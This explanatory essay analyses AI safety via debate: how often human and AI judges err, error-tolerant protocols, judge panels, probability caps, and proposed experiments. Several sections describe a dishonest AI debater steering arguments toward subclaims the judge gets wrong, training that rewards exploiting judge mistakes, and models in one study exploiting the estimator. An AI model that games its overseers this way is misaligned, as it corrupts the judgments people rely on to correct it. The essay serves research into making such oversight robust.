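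*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Judges rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all" confident) to 100 ("extremely" confident). After a debate, 61.3 per cent of their verdicts were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of 75 or more, 74 per cent were right, and raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75 per cent. Given these labels, the ratings are not probabilities, but people who call themselves extremely confident presumably expect to be wrong less often than one time in four.

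People who searched online to check an AI system's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). In a separate study by the same researchers, some people saw arguments for both possible answers before questioning the AI system. This improved accuracy on questions the system had got wrong, which is some support for debate.

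### One judgment instead of a thousand

If the opponent can find the false step, as in the prime-counting debate, the judge's errors don't accumulate over the argument. A judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of subclaims then gives the wrong verdict only about 1 per cent of the time, provided the debaters don't influence which mistakes she makes, so she doesn't need to be reliable at one in a thousand or one in a million.

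The advantage shrinks if the opponent can't find the false step. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent picks subclaims at random and may land on a false label only once in 1,024 debates (with ten rounds and ρ = 2). In the other 1,023, the judge sees a correct label and may wrongly reject it. The table shows how often an honest and a dishonest debater would then lose, and how many debates it would take to tell them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error. It assumes that the judge's error rate is known exactly.

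| Judge's error rate | Honest debater loses | Dishonest debater loses | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 506 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,023 | 3,000 |

The judge never states a probability in this protocol, but it matters a great deal whether she is wrong once in a hundred times or once in a million. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a debater barely benefits from being honest.

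### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that debaters can't influence which mistakes the judge makes. But suppose a debate could end in any of 1,000 subclaims and the judge would get 1 per cent of them wrong. A dishonest debater would then win if it could steer the debate to any of those roughly ten subclaims.

In the prime-counting debate, a dishonest debater that claims one prime too many must count some non-prime number as prime. If it knows that people often mistake 51 for a prime, it can choose 51. The honest opponent correctly traces the error to 51, but the judge believes 51 is prime and rules for the dishonest debater. A careful judge would catch the error by dividing 51 by 3, but most subclaims about science or politics have no such simple test.

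A dishonest debater can exploit one of the ten mistakes only if the mistake favours its side and the debater knows about it or stumbles on it. Training could teach a debater to exploit such mistakes without anybody intending it, because the debater receives a reward whenever its argument ends in a subclaim that the judge gets wrong in its favour.

If a debater can steer the debate towards a subclaim the judge would get wrong, her errors also accumulate in the way debate was supposed to avoid. If those errors are independent, the chance that she would get at least one of 1,000 final subclaims wrong is the same as the chance that she would make a mistake somewhere in checking a 1,000-step argument. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, she again needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

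Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge will do in a debate. Suppose Judge A always gets the same ten subclaims out of 1,000 wrong, while Judge B errs at random on 5 per cent of the subclaims she sees. Judge A is more accurate on average, at 99 per cent against 95 per cent, but a debater that knows which ten she gets wrong can fool her every time by using one of them. It can fool Judge B only 5 per cent of the time, or about 0.1 per cent if she judges the subclaim five times independently and the majority counts.

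It seems a debater could exploit some human errors. The probabilities that Friedman's officials gave to a statement and its reverse added up to 110 per cent, so they leaned towards whichever version they read. A debater who writes the subclaims can choose which version to present. One reader of the prover-estimator protocol raised a similar worry, that judges might find claims with a positive tone more probable than claims with a negative one.

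The experiments with human judges mostly measured average accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, the researchers assigned the debaters statements to defend. They point out that their results therefore don't show how judges would do against debaters who look for the claims that judges are most likely to get wrong.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

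In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, the proponent, argues that a claim is true, and the opponent argues that it is false. The opponent gets an extra power:

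1. It chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones where it rejects the human answer.
2. If the debate asks a person a marked question, the opponent can replace the answer with any other.
3. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive any errors on a fraction ε of questions. With 1,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1 per cent, the opponent can overturn ten answers. That is enough to defeat an argument that rests on one answer, but not one that has 21 favourable answers and needs only a majority of them, because 11 would still be favourable.

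A rule that covers every possible question would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start of the debate and asking it afresh each time whether it rejects a given answer. The verifier can check that the copy doesn't reject too many answers by asking it sample questions. Confirming a rejection rate below one in a million would take about three million sample questions, but an AI system can answer that many far more easily than a person can. A harder problem is that the copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance. Irving also says it is less clear what the rule achieves when debaters have limited computing power.

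The proposal depends on which questions ε refers to. If it refers to the questions people normally face, people might be wrong on only 1 per cent of them, but trained debaters could steer nine debates in ten to that 1 per cent. It could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters bring to people. Developers can collect these, but they would have to measure human errors again whenever further training changed how the debaters argue. Irving acknowledges that the limit on human errors is an assumption in either case.

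One reader objected that nobody can check ε by experiment, because many of the questions people would answer in a debate have no known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers, which would give some evidence of how often a single judge is wrong. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for their work and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

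Expert teams would find slips, but they could miss mistakes that the experts share, such as Kelvin's about the age of the Earth. Raising ε until the protocol stops working measures how much error the protocol can tolerate, not how much error people make.

The same reader also pointed out that even a tiny ε can let the opponent overturn too many answers. With a billion possible questions, an ε of one in a million lets the opponent overturn 1,000 answers. Those might include the answers to every question that bears on the claim under debate, in which case no honest argument could survive. The reader assumed that the opponent chooses its rule after learning what the debate is about, as it does in Irving's version with the saved copy.

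### Asking several judges

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 1 per cent of the 1,000 final subclaims wrong, independently of each other. At least two of them would be wrong on only 0.3 subclaims on average, so a debater would usually find nothing to exploit in a majority vote. If all three get the same ten subclaims wrong, the majority vote gets those ten wrong too.

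In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of people who voted after a debate were right 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 43.1 per cent before it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are the largest gains in the experiments, but most of the improvement seems to come from the debate itself, since single judges also reached 61.3 per cent. When people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer, their accuracy hardly changed.

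The errors of AI judges matter too, because AI systems may judge most debates in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* expects people to design the rules and audit the results instead of judging each output. Even if an audit of 300 random debates found no wrong verdict, the AI judge could still be wrong in about one debate in 100.

AI judges share many of their mistakes. *K* judges whose errors have a correlation of *c* are equivalent to about K/(1 + (K − 1)c) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/c. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels built from one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 1.1 independent judges for the first family and 1.5 for the second.

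Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 confident errors by one AI judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model.

Discussion among AI judges can spread errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that in panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Because both the models and the personalities varied, the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

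### Redundant evidence

Shared errors also weaken arguments that rely on a majority of many pieces of evidence. A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates the effect when each piece is misleading 10 per cent of the time. If the pieces failed independently, 23 of them would bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million. But if they all rely on the same source, they fail together, and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking the pieces one by one would not reveal the difference.

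Much weaker connections also do damage. For a large number of pieces with an error rate of *p* and a correlation of *c*, the method in the post gives a ceiling on the chance of a wrong majority:

c × p(1 − p) ÷ [c × p(1 − p) + (½ − p)²]

With an error rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.01, the ceiling is about 1 in 180. This correlation means that if one piece is misleading, the chance that another is too rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, which is very hard to detect.

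The post wrongly describes a flaw that makes every piece of evidence fail as the worst case. With the same correlation of 0.01, such a flaw can occur in only about one case in 900, while a flaw that makes just half of the pieces fail can occur in about one in 180. A dishonest debater would therefore do better to make a bare majority of the pieces fail more often.

As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from a debater's past debates and not relying on the majority when the ceiling is too high. It acknowledges that a patient debater could build up a clean record first. The debater also chooses which flaw the pieces share, so an auditor may not know where to look.

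### Caps and categories

Designers could cap the probability a judge may state at, say, 99 per cent. This would help most with a logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues used. Their judges received the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. The table shows the average score, without that penalty, for a judge who is right 88 per cent of the time but states a different probability.

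| Stated probability | Average score |
|---|---|
| 88% | −0.53 |
| 95% | −0.58 |
| 99% | −0.81 |
| 99.9% | −1.20 |
| 99.9999% | −2.39 |

A judge who knows nothing and always answers 50 per cent scores −1, which is better than the overconfident judge scores when she answers 99.9 per cent. Capping her answers at 99 per cent would prevent this, although 99 per cent is still much too high for her.

The debaters in that experiment received the logarithm of the judge's probability for their own answer. A losing debater therefore gains about ten points by raising that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a rise from 50 to 100 per cent is worth only one point. A floor of 1 per cent on the judge's probabilities would remove the larger reward, which depends on a distinction people make badly.

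Capping the judge's stated probability at 99 per cent doesn't change the verdict, because a judge who is sure of the wrong side still picks that side. A cap would also be harmful if designers applied it to the estimator in prover-estimator debate. If a subclaim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true and the estimator can't go above 99 per cent, the prover can always call the estimate too low and gain 0.009 on average without knowing anything about the subclaim.

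If judges chose from coarse categories such as "probably true" and "almost certain", they wouldn't have to invent precise numbers. Categories don't remove overconfidence, though. Of the statements Friedman's officials called almost certain, 32 per cent were false. Designers could correct for this by measuring how often statements in each category are true, and treating "almost certain" as 68 per cent for judges like these. But the measured frequencies would no longer apply once debaters started to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debaters would also have a reason to push judges just over the boundary between two categories, where a slight change of mind causes a jump in the reward.

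Designers could also ignore verdicts below some level of confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of 85 or above discarded almost three quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those kept were still wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate with people

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the human judgments that AI training depends on. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities for its Alignment Project, asks for several experiments that would help. These include running prover-estimator debate with human participants to measure how well it works, and making small changes to what people see in a debate to check how much the results change.

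Nobody appears to have published an experiment on prover-estimator debate with people. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran it with small language models as prover and estimator and larger ones in place of the human judge. The training failed, with the models settling into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, but the main model's limited ability may also have contributed, since it had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. They also trained the estimator with the Brier score, which gives it almost no reason to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

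A human estimator would need to make that distinction. With one hidden flaw and ten subclaims per round, the doubt about each subclaim is about one in a thousand after three rounds and one in a million after six. People are worst at judging probabilities this small, and a human prover would have to judge whether they were too high or too low.

Researchers could make the task easier by letting a computer handle the small numbers. The human estimator would only say how suspicious each subclaim is compared with the others, and the computer would divide the doubt about the whole claim among them in proportion. If a claim has a one in a thousand chance of being false and its ten subclaims look equally suspicious, the computer would assign each a one in ten thousand chance. People seem better at comparing risks than at stating their size, but it is unclear whether they could compare subclaims this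 unlikely to be false.

Shorter debates would also help. With three subclaims per round, the doubt is still about 4 per cent after three rounds, a probability people can handle. An experiment with debates this short could show whether people understand the rules and whether honest provers tend to win, though it would reveal little about extreme probabilities.

Fully testing estimates for subclaims that are false one time in a thousand would take too long. Suppose an estimator says that a kind of subclaim is false one time in a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand. Researchers would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one false subclaim. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debates and sessions with a single adviser. At that pace, 3,000 debates would take about four years.

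### A feasible test of judges

Testing only the last step, where a person judges one subclaim, would take much less work. Researchers could write 1,000 subclaims of the kind that might end a debate, all with answers they can check, such as whether a paragraph supports a statement or whether a short calculation is right. Ten people would judge each subclaim and say how sure they are. The researchers would then give the 20 subclaims that people most often got wrong to 100 new people. At 30 seconds per answer, these 12,000 judgments would take 100 hours.

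The new group's answers would show whether a debater could benefit from steering. Suppose the first group makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, an error rate of 1 per cent. If these are random slips, the new group will also be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, or about 20 times in its 2,000 answers. But if everybody in the first group got the same ten subclaims wrong, and the new people share those mistakes, they will make about 1,000 errors. The first group's average accuracy is the same in both cases, but the new group would make about 50 times as many errors in the second.

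With a few changes, the experiment could also test some of the protections. Researchers could randomly assign people in the new group to answer in percentages, as "1 in X" or in a few categories, and see which format produces the fewest confident mistakes. They could show half the people the reverse of each subclaim, as Friedman did, to measure how much a debater could gain from the wording. Because many people judge the same subclaims, researchers could measure how strongly their errors are correlated, and therefore how much a panel of judges could help.

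The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling debate judges' errors with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell true claims from false ones from how inclined she is to say "true". For example, a judge who accepts 99 per cent of true subclaims and 5 per cent of false ones is good at telling them apart but leans towards acceptance, which favours a debater who makes false claims. The approach would help describe ordinary errors. But the standard model assumes that evidence follows a bell curve, and its predictions for error rates near one in a thousand depend heavily on that assumption. It would also miss the ten subclaims that a debater looks for, unless researchers fitted it to each subclaim separately.

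The 1,000 subclaims would be a small sample of what a capable debater could write, so researchers should also pay people, or train AI systems, to write new ones that judges get wrong. A high error rate on these would quickly show that debaters can steer judges. A low error rate would be weaker evidence that they can't, because a better debater might find subclaims that these writers missed. Even if the new group judged all 2,000 correctly, this would support an error rate of at most about 1 in 670, and only for subclaims like the ones it saw.
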